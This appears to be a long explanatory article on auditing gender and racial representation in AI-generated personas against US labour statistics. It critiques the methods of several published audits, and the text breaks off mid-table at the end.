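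The correction also raises housekeepers' entropy, a measure of variety, from 1.54 to 1.62. The first figure uses their four overlapping shares and the second uses the first four groups in this table, both rescaled to add up to 100%. The real workforce is therefore slightly more varied than it appears in the published columns, which strengthens the audit's finding that most models concentrate each occupation in too few groups.

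Another solution is to change the prompt so that one field asks whether the person is Hispanic or Latino and another asks for their race, with several races allowed. The auditor can then count the personas exactly as BLS counts workers and compare them with Table 11 as it stands. But the extra field may also change the output distribution, because a model may produce different answers after filling in whether a housekeeper is Hispanic than when it fills in only "ethnicity". For personas already generated with the old prompt, the auditor still has to change the reference.

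### Black women and other combinations

Individual records also give the shares of combinations that Table 11 leaves out, such as Black women. Without them, an auditor can only calculate limits, in the same way as for White and Hispanic workers:

| Occupation, 2025 | Women | Black | Black women, lowest possible | Black women, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing assistants | 86.9% | 39.3% | 26.2% | 39.3% |
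| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4% | 15.0% |
| Security guards | 22.9% | 36.0% | 0% | 22.9% |

A set of AI-generated security guard personas could have the right share of women and the right share of Black people without including any Black women. An audit based on the table would find no gap for either group.

BLS publishes some figures by sex and race together for broad groups of occupations. According to its report on race and ethnicity, 42% of employed Black women worked in management, professional and related occupations in 2023, compared with 30% of employed Black men. But an auditor needs the share of workers in an occupation who are Black women, rather than the share of Black women who work in it, and usually needs it for a single occupation. The auditor can calculate this from the individual survey records, preferably those of the larger American Community Survey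 if the occupation is small.

Broad categories can hide a poor match even when nobody combines them. Asian Indians made up 26% of Asian people in the 2023 labour force, Chinese people 21% and Filipinos 15%. A set whose Asian personas were all Chinese could still match the Asian column perfectly. Smaller groups may have no column to be compared with. BLS leaves American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up about 1% of the labour force, out of many tables because it interviews so few of them.

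### The combined question of 2024

The separate questions follow a federal standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 1977. It originally had four race categories and a separate choice between Hispanic and not Hispanic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), a 1997 revision split the combined category for Asians and Pacific Islanders in two and made self-identification the preferred method.

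In March 2024, OMB's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* replaced the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin with one. "Hispanic or Latino" is now listed with White, Black, Asian and the other groups, and people may choose as many as apply. OMB also added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the older standard counts as White. The change followed years of testing. In a Census Bureau experiment completed in 2012, people were more likely to answer a combined question than a separate one about Hispanic origin, according to the Congressional Research Service.

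If BLS adopted the combined question, a housekeeper who chose only "Hispanic or Latino" would no longer count as White. The White share of housekeepers could fall from about 75% towards 30% even if the workforce stayed the same. The new figures would suit single-label personas better, although an auditor would still have to check how BLS classified people who chose both "Hispanic" and "White". Comparisons with earlier editions of Table 11 would become unreliable. The new Middle Eastern or North African category would also remove a smaller false gap. At present, if a model labels an invented Lebanese American pharmacist "Middle Eastern", that persona matches no column in the table, although BLS would normally count a real Lebanese American pharmacist as White.

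Auditors will have to wait for agencies to adopt the new standard for race and ethnicity categories. In September 2025, OMB confirmed that the standard remained in effect but postponed two deadlines. In March 2026, it gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their adoption plans. Existing surveys have until September 28, 2029 to comply, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*.

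The Census Bureau planned to introduce the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, according to *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported that the bureau reversed this decision in a notice dated May 11, 2026, and will keep the 1997 categories. The latest Table 11 also uses the 1997 categories, so both main references for US persona audits still have overlapping race and ethnicity categories.

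Two further proposals could reduce the data available to auditors. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to stop collecting EEO-1 reports from large employers, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). In September the Census Bureau proposed restricting demographic questions in the ten-yearly census, arguing in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the census should be "colorblind". That proposal would end census questions about race, according to *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026).

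The census proposal would not directly remove race from the CPS, but it could make the CPS figures less accurate, because the survey's population controls start from the census. Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*, has warned that losing these questions would weaken the benchmarks for most government and private surveys (summarised in Grossi, 2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*). Both plans were still proposals in mid-November 2026.

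### Nonbinary personas

Neither the old standard nor the new one covers gender. Table 11 has only two categories, women and men, so any nonbinary workers are counted in those groups, while nonbinary personas have their own label. This can create another false gap, because the personas' shares of women and men depend on whether the auditor includes nonbinary personas in the total.

Suppose a model invents 1,000 pharmacists, of whom 610 are women, 340 are men and 50 are nonbinary. Women are 61.0% of the whole set, 1.7 points below the official 62.7%. If the auditor leaves out the nonbinary personas, women are 610 of 950, or 64.2%, which is 1.5 points above the official figure. Leaving them out matters far more when a prompt produces mostly nonbinary personas. One prompt in the personality experiment by Amidei and colleagues made 89% of personas nonbinary, so excluding them would leave only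 about a ninth of the set to compare.

The table doesn't show which of the two totals to use, but an auditor can report the gap for women with each total and give the share of nonbinary personas separately.

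## The audit of 1.5 million personas in 41 occupations

The main findings about race in the audit by van der Linden and colleagues remain when recalculated from the published coefficients, although the shortage of White personas shrinks. The audit's significance tests are less reliable because they compare the personas with values unrelated to the workforce.

### Four models and one prompt

The audit covers OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Mistral Medium from the French company Mistral AI, and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Van der Linden and colleagues sent each model the same short prompt for 41 job titles, at the default temperature. They collected 10,000 personas per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, where they collected 1,000 because its interface handled large batches poorly. They replaced the fewer than 1% of replies that had missing or faulty fields with new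 ones. These counts add up to about 1.27 million personas, although the paper reports more than 1.5 million. Collecting 10,000 per occupation from all four models would have produced 1.64 million.

The audit compares its personas with the CPS annual averages for 2023. Each occupation had to employ at least 50,000 people, and the list largely follows an older audit of image search results. That older audit, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* by Kay, Matuszek and Munson, reduced BLS's 535 occupations to 45. It dropped occupations with no obvious search term and those that brought up the wrong pictures, such as "dishwasher", which mostly returned machines. The 45 did not differ clearly from the full list in gender or ethnic mix. That is some reassurance about the 41, but they are not a random sample, and the reasons for leaving out dishwashers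 don't apply to written personas.

### Nearly every persona has the same gender

Van der Linden and colleagues found that the median top share for gender across the 41 occupations was 1.00 for DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Gemini. So in at least half of the occupations, DeepSeek and Mistral made practically all the personas women or practically all of them men. The large samples help to establish this. If 10,000 personas include no men, the rate of men under that prompt is probably below 3 in 10,000, while 1,000 personas with no men could show only that it is probably below about 3 in 1,000.

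The majority gender among a model's personas usually matched the majority in the BLS data, differing in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%). Even a model that gave every persona the majority gender for its occupation would produce gaps. If all its software developers were men, for example, its share of women would be 20 points below the BLS share.

A reversal produces a much larger gap than that. The gap for women is about −20 when a model makes nearly all its software developers men, and about +80 when it makes nearly all of them women. Women were most over-represented among engineers, software developers, authors and biologists, so software developers probably account for some of the 27 reversals. Men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, where the models exaggerated an existing male majority by leaving out the few women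 in those jobs.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) found a similar loss of variety when it compared data generated by 15 models with seven real social surveys. When the prompts gave few details about a person, the models tended to reduce the variety of real people to a few simple types. The audit's persona prompt also gave few details, supplying only a job title and a country.

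### Chefs, nurses and housekeepers

The average gaps, which run from −31 points for White workers to +17 for Hispanic workers, hide enormous differences between occupations. These are some of the largest gaps that van der Linden and colleagues report:

| Occupation | Model | Group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioner | Mistral | Hispanic | +92 |
| Nurse | Mistral | Hispanic | +90 |
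| Customer service representative | DeepSeek | Hispanic | +80 |
| Chef | DeepSeek | Hispanic | +79 |
| Librarian | DeepSeek | Asian | +82 |
| Bartender | Mistral | White | −80 |

No share can exceed 100%, so a gap of +92 points means that at most 8% of real nurse practitioners are Hispanic and at least 92% of Mistral's are. Likewise, at least 79% of DeepSeek's chefs are Hispanic. Sampling error in the CPS is about 15 points either way for the smallest occupations, which is too small to explain gaps like these.

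GPT-4's housekeepers were nearly all Hispanic women, so they were skewed by both gender and ethnicity. Black personas were almost absent from many occupations, but GPT-4 did produce them as security guards and bus drivers, which van der Linden and colleagues regard as stereotyped roles.

The researchers also chose the four models to see whether a developer's country or safety record made a difference. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded AI companies on safety. It gave OpenAI and Google a C and DeepSeek an F, and did not grade Mistral. By the paper's main estimates, White workers in a typical occupation were underrepresented by 24 percentage points with GPT-4, 44 with Gemini and 18 with DeepSeek. This order doesn't match the safety grades, but four models are too few to separate the effect of safety work or nationality from other differences between companies.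 Gemini's personas were the least uniform in gender but had the largest shortage of White workers, so we can infer little about a model's accuracy in one attribute from its variety in another.

The personas also included salaries, and every model ranked the occupations by pay in roughly the same order as BLS, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.80. For chief executives, GPT-4's median salary was 132% above the BLS figure, and Gemini's was 1,425% above it, or about 15 times as high. This may partly be because the BLS category includes the heads of small organisations, while the models may have described heads of large corporations. In occupations where a model produced both women and men, the typical difference in pay between them was zero, compared with about $7,000 in men's favour in the BLS data. Equal pay is inaccurate as a description of the labour market, but few people would call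 it a harmful stereotype.

### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

A model can have too many women everywhere, or it can have too many in jobs that women already dominate and too few in the rest. Kay and colleagues called the second pattern stereotype exaggeration. Following their work and *An Image of Society* (2021), a later audit of image search, van der Linden and colleagues used a regression to tell the two apart. For each model and group, it fits one curve through the 41 occupations:

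ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β(x − m)

Here y is the group's share among the personas in an occupation, x is its share in the BLS data, and m is the median of x across the occupations. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which keeps the predicted share between 0% and 100%. In an occupation at the median, x − m is zero, so α alone determines the predicted share. The slope β describes how quickly the persona share rises with the BLS share.

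In one version of the fit for women and GPT-4, α is −0.137, β is 10.06 and m is 0.36. For an occupation that is 36% female, the log-odds are −0.137. The odds are then e^−0.137 = 0.87, and the predicted share is 0.87/1.87, or 47%. That is an upward shift of 11 points. For an occupation that is 60% female, like the invented pharmacists, the log-odds are

−0.137 + 10.06 × (0.60 − 0.36) = 2.28

which corresponds to odds of nearly 10 to 1 and a share of 91%. The same calculation with Gemini's coefficients, −0.517 and 4.68, gives a very different curve:

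| Women in the BLS data | Predicted for GPT-4 | Predicted for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 15% |
| 36% | 47% | 37% |
| 60% | 91% | 65% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 88% |

Compared with the BLS figures, GPT-4 underrepresents women in occupations where they are rare and overrepresents them in all the others. Gemini's share of women stays within about five percentage points of the BLS figures across the whole range of occupations.

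Yet the published p-values make Gemini's exaggeration look almost certain. They test whether β differs from 1, and Gemini's slope is (4.68 − 1)/0.92 = 4.0 standard errors above 1, so p is about 0.00006. But 1 is the wrong value to test if x is the plain share. If the personas matched BLS exactly in every occupation, y would equal x, and the slope of the log-odds at any point would be

1 / (x(1 − x))

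This is never less than 4, its value when x is 50%. It is 4.3 at 36% and 11.1 at 10%. If the occupations were spread evenly between 0% and 100% women, a straight line through these values would have a slope of about 5. Gemini's slope is slightly below that, so it is not evidence of exaggeration. The slopes for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek are between two and four standard errors above 5, so those three models seem to exaggerate, as expected from their top shares of 0.99 and 1.00.

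The objection holds only if x is the BLS share itself. If the regression used the log-odds of the share instead, a slope of 1 would mean exact agreement and the test would be correct. The paper describes its slopes as being on a logit (log-odds) scale, which could mean either, but its printed results suggest the plain share. Besides β, van der Linden and colleagues report a "slope deviation", which for White workers is +1.52 for GPT-4, −0.06 for Gemini, +0.36 for Mistral and +1.24 for DeepSeek. The formula with the plain share reproduces all four to within about 0.02, if each is the average rise between occupations that are 65% and 88% White, minus 1. With the log-odds, Gemini's deviation would be almost +3. The released scripts could settle the question. If this inference is right, the slope deviations are on a sensible scale and only the p-values are wrong. Auditors can avoid the problem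 by fitting the same curve to the BLS shares themselves and using the resulting slope as the benchmark.

### Counting occupations or personas

The tests of α have a similar fault, however one reads x. They compare α with 0, the log-odds of a 50% share, whatever the BLS share is. For White workers and GPT-4, α is 0.039 with a standard error of 0.202, which means a predicted share of 51% in occupations that are typically 79% White. The published p-value of 0.847 shows only that 51% is close to 50%, not that there is no shift. The log-odds of 79% are 1.30, more than six standard errors above α.

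The error can also make a trivial difference look important. For the share of Hispanic workers among DeepSeek's personas, the main results show a shift of −0.5 percentage points, marked with three stars (p < 0.001). The predicted share of about 18% is certainly different from 50%, but it hardly differs from the BLS share.

Those starred results come from a second version of the regression, which van der Linden and colleagues call robust because it gives less weight to unusual occupations. For women and GPT-4, α is −0.137 in the raw fit and −0.132 in the robust one, but its standard error falls from 0.226 to 0.006. The 95% interval for the share of women in a median occupation runs from 36% to 58% in the raw fit, just reaching the BLS figure of 36%, and from 46.4% to 47.0% in the robust fit.

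A difference that large suggests that the sample size is 41 occupations in the raw fit and 410,000 personas in the robust fit. DeepSeek has a tenth as many personas as Mistral, which would make its standard errors about three times as large if each persona were an independent observation. Its standard error for women is nearly four times Mistral's in the robust fit (0.026 against 0.007), but almost the same in the raw fit (0.342 against 0.336). Van der Linden and colleagues justify DeepSeek's smaller sample by saying that their regressions give weight to occupations, not to the number of personas, but that appears to be true only of the raw fit.

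Either count can be appropriate. Someone who wants to know how GPT-4 handled these 41 job titles with this prompt can count personas, and the random error is tiny. But a claim that GPT-4 favours women in American jobs also covers titles outside the list. Generating another 10,000 nurses would provide no more evidence about surveyors, or about how GPT-4 responds to a differently worded prompt.

The next table therefore uses the raw fit. It gives each group's predicted share in an occupation at the BLS median, followed by the distance from that median in standard errors. A distance of more than about two is unlikely to be chance:

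| Group | BLS median | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36% | 47% (+1.9) | 37% (+0.2) | 46% (+1.3) | 46% (+1.2) |
| White | 79% | 51% (−6.2) | 35% (−12.1) | 44% (−6.1) | 59% (−3.5) |
| Black | 11% | 0.7% (−6.3) | 2.2% (−6.0) | 0.5% (−3.8) | under 0.1% (−6.6) |
| Hispanic | 18% | 30% (+3.0) | 29% (+3.4) | 38% (+3.9) | 33% (+2.7) |
| Asian | 4% | 3% (−1.2) | 20% (+9.8) | 7% (+0.9) | 10% (+2.3) |

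The shortage of Black personas is the most secure result in the audit. In an occupation where 11% of real workers are Black, the predicted share of Black personas is below 3% for every model. The excess of Hispanic personas also appears in all four models. The excess of Asian personas is much less general than the average of +12 points suggests. Gemini produces too many Asian personas in typical occupations, and DeepSeek may too, but GPT-4 and Mistral are close to the BLS share in those occupations. Mistral's largest excesses are in particular jobs such as biologist.

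The BLS White share needs a correction because it includes most Hispanic workers. With a median Hispanic share of 18%, this overlap accounts for about 16 points of the gap, so a fair reference is roughly 63%. DeepSeek's 59% is within chance variation of that figure, while the other three models' shares are still too low.

No model shows a clear shift for women, though GPT-4 comes close. The paper's starred results for women are much more definite, and two of them have opposite signs.

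### A negative total from mostly positive models

In the robust fits, the estimated shift for women is +10.7 points for GPT-4, +9.1 for DeepSeek, +6.9 for Mistral and −7.6 for Gemini. Van der Linden and colleagues got −6.1 when they pooled the four models, but the four estimates average +4.8. DeepSeek's smaller sample doesn't explain the difference, because weighting each model by its number of personas still gives +3.5.

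The most likely cause is how a robust fit treats all-or-nothing results. If ten occupations are each 36% female, and a model produces only women in four of them and only men in the other six, then on average 40% of its personas are women, a gap of +4 percentage points. A robust fit gives less weight to points far from its curve. If the curve settles near the six occupations with no women, the four with only women become outliers, and the estimated share drops towards zero. The gap is then close to −36, though the personas are the same.

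The robust weighting changes Gemini's shift for women from about +1 point in the raw fit to −7.6. The raw shifts for the other three models are all about +10 or +11, so no model has too few women in a median occupation until the robust weights are applied. Giving less weight to an occupation in which a model makes everyone a woman removes part of what the audit was meant to measure, because that outlier is a correct record of what the model did. Robust regression is a sensible precaution when an outlier might be a recording error.

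The pooled figure of −6.1 is therefore a poor summary of how the four models represent women. The simple average of the gaps across occupations shows a modest excess of women, and that average and the top share together would summarize each model better than a single number.

### Other prompts, tools and later models

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits on how far their results extend. They recommend that future audits use five to ten paraphrases of the prompt and vary the temperature. They also note that a different regression might give different magnitudes, especially in occupations with very high or low shares. As one alternative, they suggest weighting occupations by employment. Their averages count drafters as much as nurses, although the US has many more nurses. Equal weights suit a question about job titles, but a company that generates a whole workforce of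 personas would need weights that match the jobs it asks for.

The audit did not examine the personas' biographies or motivations, so it would treat two sets of nurses with the same gender and ethnic mix as equal, even if only one set described the women's reasons for working quite differently from the men's.

Results for a model on its own may not apply to a chatbot that can search the web and run code. In an informal test outside the main audit, van der Linden and colleagues asked xAI's Grok 4 for a persona. It looked up demographic figures online, wrote a short program that picked gender and ethnicity at random with set probabilities, and showed the user the code. This procedure would not give nearly every persona in an occupation the same gender. But the program drew names from short, stereotyped lists, with "Jamal Washington" for a Black man and "Wei Chen" for an Asian one.

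Providers have since retired some of the audited versions, so some of the gaps were measured in models that many users can no longer access. Their successors do not necessarily have smaller gaps. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 120,000 personas from 12 models and found that larger and newer models were not consistently fairer, and that some biases declined in one release and returned in a later one.

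## Audits that use other models, other references or none

Van der Linden and colleagues found a modest surplus of women among invented workers. Several other audits found a much larger one, and a few found too many men. Differences between models and prompts explain more of this disagreement than the choice of reference does.

### One model at four stages of training

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, audited OLMo 3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

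The researchers asked all four versions for short narratives about a worker's life and left the gender open. They used 15 occupations, with and without a university degree, at four temperatures, and collected 20 narratives for each combination:

15 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 9,600 narratives

A regression then compared the odds of a female persona at each stage with the odds for the base model. The odds were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. How much this changes the share of women depends on where the share starts:

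| Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The regression assumes the same odds ratio in every occupation, so the table shows an average pattern and not measured results for particular jobs.

Nearly three quarters of the total shift, measured in log-odds, comes at the first step, when the prompt changed too. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a first-person passage to complete, while the trained versions received an instruction. Chen and colleagues moved one model's share of women by 23 points by changing only the type of prompt, so the odds ratio of 2.31 may partly reflect the new wording. The three trained versions all received the same instruction, and between SFT and RLVR the odds rose by a factor of 3.14/2.31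 = 1.36, which would raise a share of 50% to 58%. This rise is uncertain too, because the published results compare each stage only with the base model, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 after SFT, 2.14 to 4.62 after RLVR).

These odds ratios do not depend on BLS data, since they compare versions of the model with one another. BLS data matter for the audit's other main result, that the model's share of women exceeds the workforce's in all but the most male-dominated occupations. For "scientist", the reference is the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations, which also includes psychologists and laboratory technicians. If that group were 50% women and scientists in the narrower sense were 42%, a model that made half its scientists women would have a gap of zero instead of +8 percentage points.

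"Engineer" and "teacher" are also compared with broad groups. The group for teachers includes librarians and professors, and professors have their own row in the audit. "Entrepreneur" is matched to "Managers, all other", which describes company founders poorly. The remaining 11 titles, such as nurse and carpenter, have closer matches, so the general pattern doesn't depend on these four.

The choice of occupations could also have inflated the surplus of women, but it probably did not create it. Gadhia and colleagues chose some occupations because BLS reports mostly men in them and the base model produced mostly women, and they had no group with the opposite pattern. But the base model also produced too many women in nearly all of the 84 titles from which they chose.

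### Errors in reading gender from a story

A narrative has no gender field, so the auditor has to infer the subject's gender. Gadhia and colleagues used another language model, flan-t5-xl, to label each subject as male, female or not stated. They tested it on another 9,600 narratives whose prompts stated the gender. The label matched the prompt in 90.5% of cases, was the other gender in 5.5%, and was missing in 4.0%. Among narratives that received a gender label, the mismatch rate was 5.5/96 = 5.7%. Some of these mismatches may not be the classifier's errors, because the model that wrote the narrative could have given the subject a different gender from the one in the prompt.

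If the classifier mislabels women and men equally often, a true share p of women becomes

measured share = 0.943p + 0.057(1 − p)

If men and women are mislabelled at the same rate, a true share of 5% women appears as 10%, 50% stays at 50%, and 90% appears as 85%. Such errors create a false surplus of women only where women are a minority, and the surplus is largest where women are rarest. The audit found no surplus in the most male-dominated occupations, so these errors are unlikely to explain the surplus elsewhere. Errors in one direction would be more serious. If every mistake were a man labelled as a woman, a true share of 20% would appear as 29%. The paper gives only the overall error rate, which doesn't rule this out.

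Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, counted gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." instead. Their method was more than 99.6% accurate for each gender on texts whose prompts specified the gender, but it leaves out texts without such words. That would have been a problem for Gadhia and colleagues, because 15.9% of their test narratives were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

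### Does the surplus come from the training data?

OLMo 3's fine-tuning data are public, so Gadhia and colleagues could look for the cause of the surplus. The data contain 7.7% more female words, such as "she" and "mother", than male ones (2,412,130 against 2,239,724). Raising the odds of a female persona by 7.7% would increase a 50% share to 52%, not 70%. And where one of the 15 occupations appears in the data, the worker is usually a man.

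This makes it unlikely that the model is simply copying word frequencies, but it doesn't rule out the training data as a cause. The 2.1 million examples cover many kinds of task, and a small number of stories about invented people could influence personas more than the rest of the data. Testing that would require retraining the model without those stories.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* suggests that developers' efforts to make models helpful and fair caused the surplus of women. Its evidence is a comparison with GPT-2 XL, which was built before such training was common and gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from later models in size and training text. OLMo 3's base model produced too many women before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

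### Workforce shares and stereotype ratings

The same study compared one set of stories with two references, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the model. One reference was the BLS share of men in each of 106 occupations. The other came from a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women, on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating became a percentage by the formula

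male association = (rating − 1)/6 × 100%

The ten models' shares of men were, on average, 14 to 29 percentage points below the BLS shares and 19 to 35 points below the ratings. Changing the reference moved every model's average gap by the same 5.4 points because the stories stayed the same. The models differed by up to 15 points on the same prompt and reference.

The order of the occupations gives another comparison. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

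τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Across the ten models, it averaged 0.56 with the BLS ranking and 0.65 with the ratings, and every model agreed more closely with the ratings. If there were no ties, these averages would mean that about 78% of occupation pairs were in the same order as in the BLS data and 82% as in the ratings. Adding women to every occupation need not change the ranking, so a model can generate too many women and still follow stereotypes about which jobs are most female.

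Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, had also found a closer match with human ratings than with BLS shares, using a different task. They gave models ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked whom the pronoun meant. For "he", the correlation (tau) was 0.67 with human ratings and 0.50 with BLS shares. For "she", the correlations were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.46.

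Part of the difference may come from the references. People rated "writer" and "author" separately, but BLS has one row for both, so they have the same rank in the BLS data. The models might therefore agree better with the ratings even if they had learned equally from both sources. The evidence that models follow beliefs more closely than employment is consistent, but the margin is small.

### Differences that a count cannot detect

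Mickel and colleagues counted the women among personas in 63 occupations and compared how language models described women and men. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b to "Generate a persona of a" worker or to write a biography, 100 times per prompt. On average, women outnumbered men and made up a larger share than in the BLS data. This was also true in many mostly male occupations, though not in manual ones such as plumber and carpenter, where the share of women had hardly changed.

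To compare descriptions, the researchers collected the words that appeared significantly more often for one gender within the same occupation. They then requested personas that were explicitly women or men and collected the distinctive words in the same way. Each word has a position in a mathematical space in which words with similar uses lie close together. For a set of words S, the score is

Δ = d(S‖W) − d(S‖M)

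W and M are the distinctive words from the prompts that specified women and men. d(S‖W) is the average distance from each word in S to the nearest word in W. Suppose the model describes female engineers without being asked for women, and their distinctive words lie 0.2 from W and 0.5 from M. Their score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which means they resemble the words the model uses when told to describe a woman. If gender made no difference to the descriptions, women and men would have equal scores.

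The words used with women and men differed significantly in all three models, and on average the difference was larger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. Words about empathy, appearance, resilience and advocacy appeared mostly with women, and words about most sports with men. Words about family were more typical of men, so not every difference followed a familiar stereotype. In the first version of the study, Mickel and colleagues chose the categories after reading the words, which left room for judgement. For the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, they grouped the words automatically, and some of the groups still matched known stereotypes, such as women as compassionate.

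The method needs enough personas of both genders, so Mickel and colleagues left out any occupation in which either gender was below 10%. That rule would exclude most of the occupations in van der Linden and colleagues' audit, where several models made almost everyone the same gender.

Gadhia and colleagues obtained a different result, but they measured how much the content of narratives varied within each set, and a set of stories can use stereotyped words and still vary in content. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's narratives about women were 0.23 standard deviations more varied than those about men. After SFT, they were about 0.50 standard deviations less varied, because training had added much more variety to the narratives about men. This disadvantage for women did not appear when the model chose the gender itself, so an audit that specifies gender may not predict what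 happens when users leave it open.

BLS has no figures for nonbinary people, so Mickel and colleagues also cite a survey which found that about 1.6% of people in the United States are nonbinary. GPT-3.5 and Llama produced no nonbinary personas, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations. With 200 texts per occupation and a true rate of 1.6% in each, only two or three occupations would have none by chance. The survey figure covers all adults, so it doesn't show how the share varies by occupation.

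### Self-descriptions by real people

A difference between invented women and men may also exist between real ones, and the scores above cannot show whether it does. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, therefore used texts by real people as their reference. They asked 126 Americans six questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and obtained 756 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The researchers repeated this with four levels of demographic detail, from race alone to a full profile:

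126 × 4 × 3 = 1,512 personas

This reference is unsuitable for counting how many personas belong to each racial group. The prompt always stated the participant's race, so the personas' racial mix matched the participants' by design. The researchers also deliberately recruited many people from small groups. American Indians and Alaska Natives were 22 of the 126 participants but make up only about 1% of the US labour force. This recruitment gave the sample the coverage needed to compare descriptions within each group.

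The participants' most distinctive words were ordinary ones such as "people", "work" and "time", whatever their race. The personas of minority groups mentioned "heritage", "community" and "resilience" far more, and Hispanic personas also mentioned their "abuela" (grandmother). The personas' language was also unusually positive. On one measure of sentiment, Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48.

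Some of this contrast comes from the design. The prompts began with phrases such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", but nobody reminded the participants of their race before they wrote. The form of the prompt cannot explain everything, though, because the prompts for White personas had the same form and produced few racial words. The comparison of style is weaker. The instructions asked participants for at least 500 words per question in a survey that took up to 30 minutes. Few people can write the required 3,000 words in that time, so hurried answers may partly explain why the personas' sentences were more complex.

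### Censuses and statistics from other countries

The general population may be a better reference than the workforce for the many stories that are not about workers. It includes children and retired people, who belong in stories about school or love but rarely in stories about work. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) gave models open-ended prompts for stories set in the United States and compared the characters with the US Census. A related version of the study covers stories of learning, labour and love, and reports widespread biases.

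The researchers estimated a character's race from the name. Maria was 72.3% likely to be Latine (Latino or Latina) and Priya 68.2% likely to be Asian. If an auditor adds up these likelihoods, 100 stories about Priya count as about 68 Asian characters, even if she is Asian in all 100. The total then looks more racially mixed than the stories are, because of an error in measuring the personas, not in the census. A count would also miss how the plots treat characters, some of whom exist mainly to be rescued by others. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to nationality.

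Models can over-represent a majority group, although US audits tend to find too few White workers. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* compared Indian census data with more than 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo about weddings and other events in India. The model greatly over-represented the dominant religion and castes, even when the prompt encouraged diversity. India's last completed census dates from 2011, but the mix of religions changes too slowly for the age of the data to explain a large gap.

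*A Tale as Old as Time*, Konstantina Timoleon's 2025 master's thesis at ETH Zurich, used Swiss labour statistics for occupations outside the United States. Gadhia and colleagues used a similar design and reported that both commercial and open models again produced too many women. The surplus therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of the CPS, such as its treatment of second jobs.

Official statistics do not cover every activity. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) instead used a survey of people's views as its reference. Models reproduced national patterns when asked about them directly, but produced too many men when they wrote media texts in local languages. For household tasks, the study compared its survey with outside research and found a correlation of 0.94 across eight comparisons from four countries. With so few comparisons, the true correlation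 could be as low as about 0.7.

### Association without an outside population

The Persona Brainstorm Audit, which *When LLMs Imagine People* introduced, uses no outside population. It measures how strongly two attributes go together within a set of personas, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of personas, and k and r are the numbers of categories of the two attributes. To find χ², one calculates how many personas each combination of categories would contain if the attributes were unrelated, subtracts that from the actual number, squares the difference and divides it by the expected number. χ² is the sum of the results for all combinations. V is 0 if the attributes are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible.

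Suppose that a set has 500 nursing assistants and 500 construction labourers, with nearly the same shares of women as in Table 11 for 2025. That gives 435 women among the nursing assistants and 24 among the labourers, or 459 in total. If gender and occupation were unrelated, each job would have 229.5 women and 270.5 men. Each of the four numbers is off by 205.5, so

χ² = 2 × 205.5²/229.5 + 2 × 205.5²/270.5 ≈ 680

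V = √(680 / (1,000 × 1)) ≈ 0.82

For a table of this size, statisticians conventionally call an association large from 0.5. A near-perfect copy of the workforce would therefore count as very biased. Other sets show the opposite problem:

| Women among nursing assistants | Women among labourers | V | Gaps from Table 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
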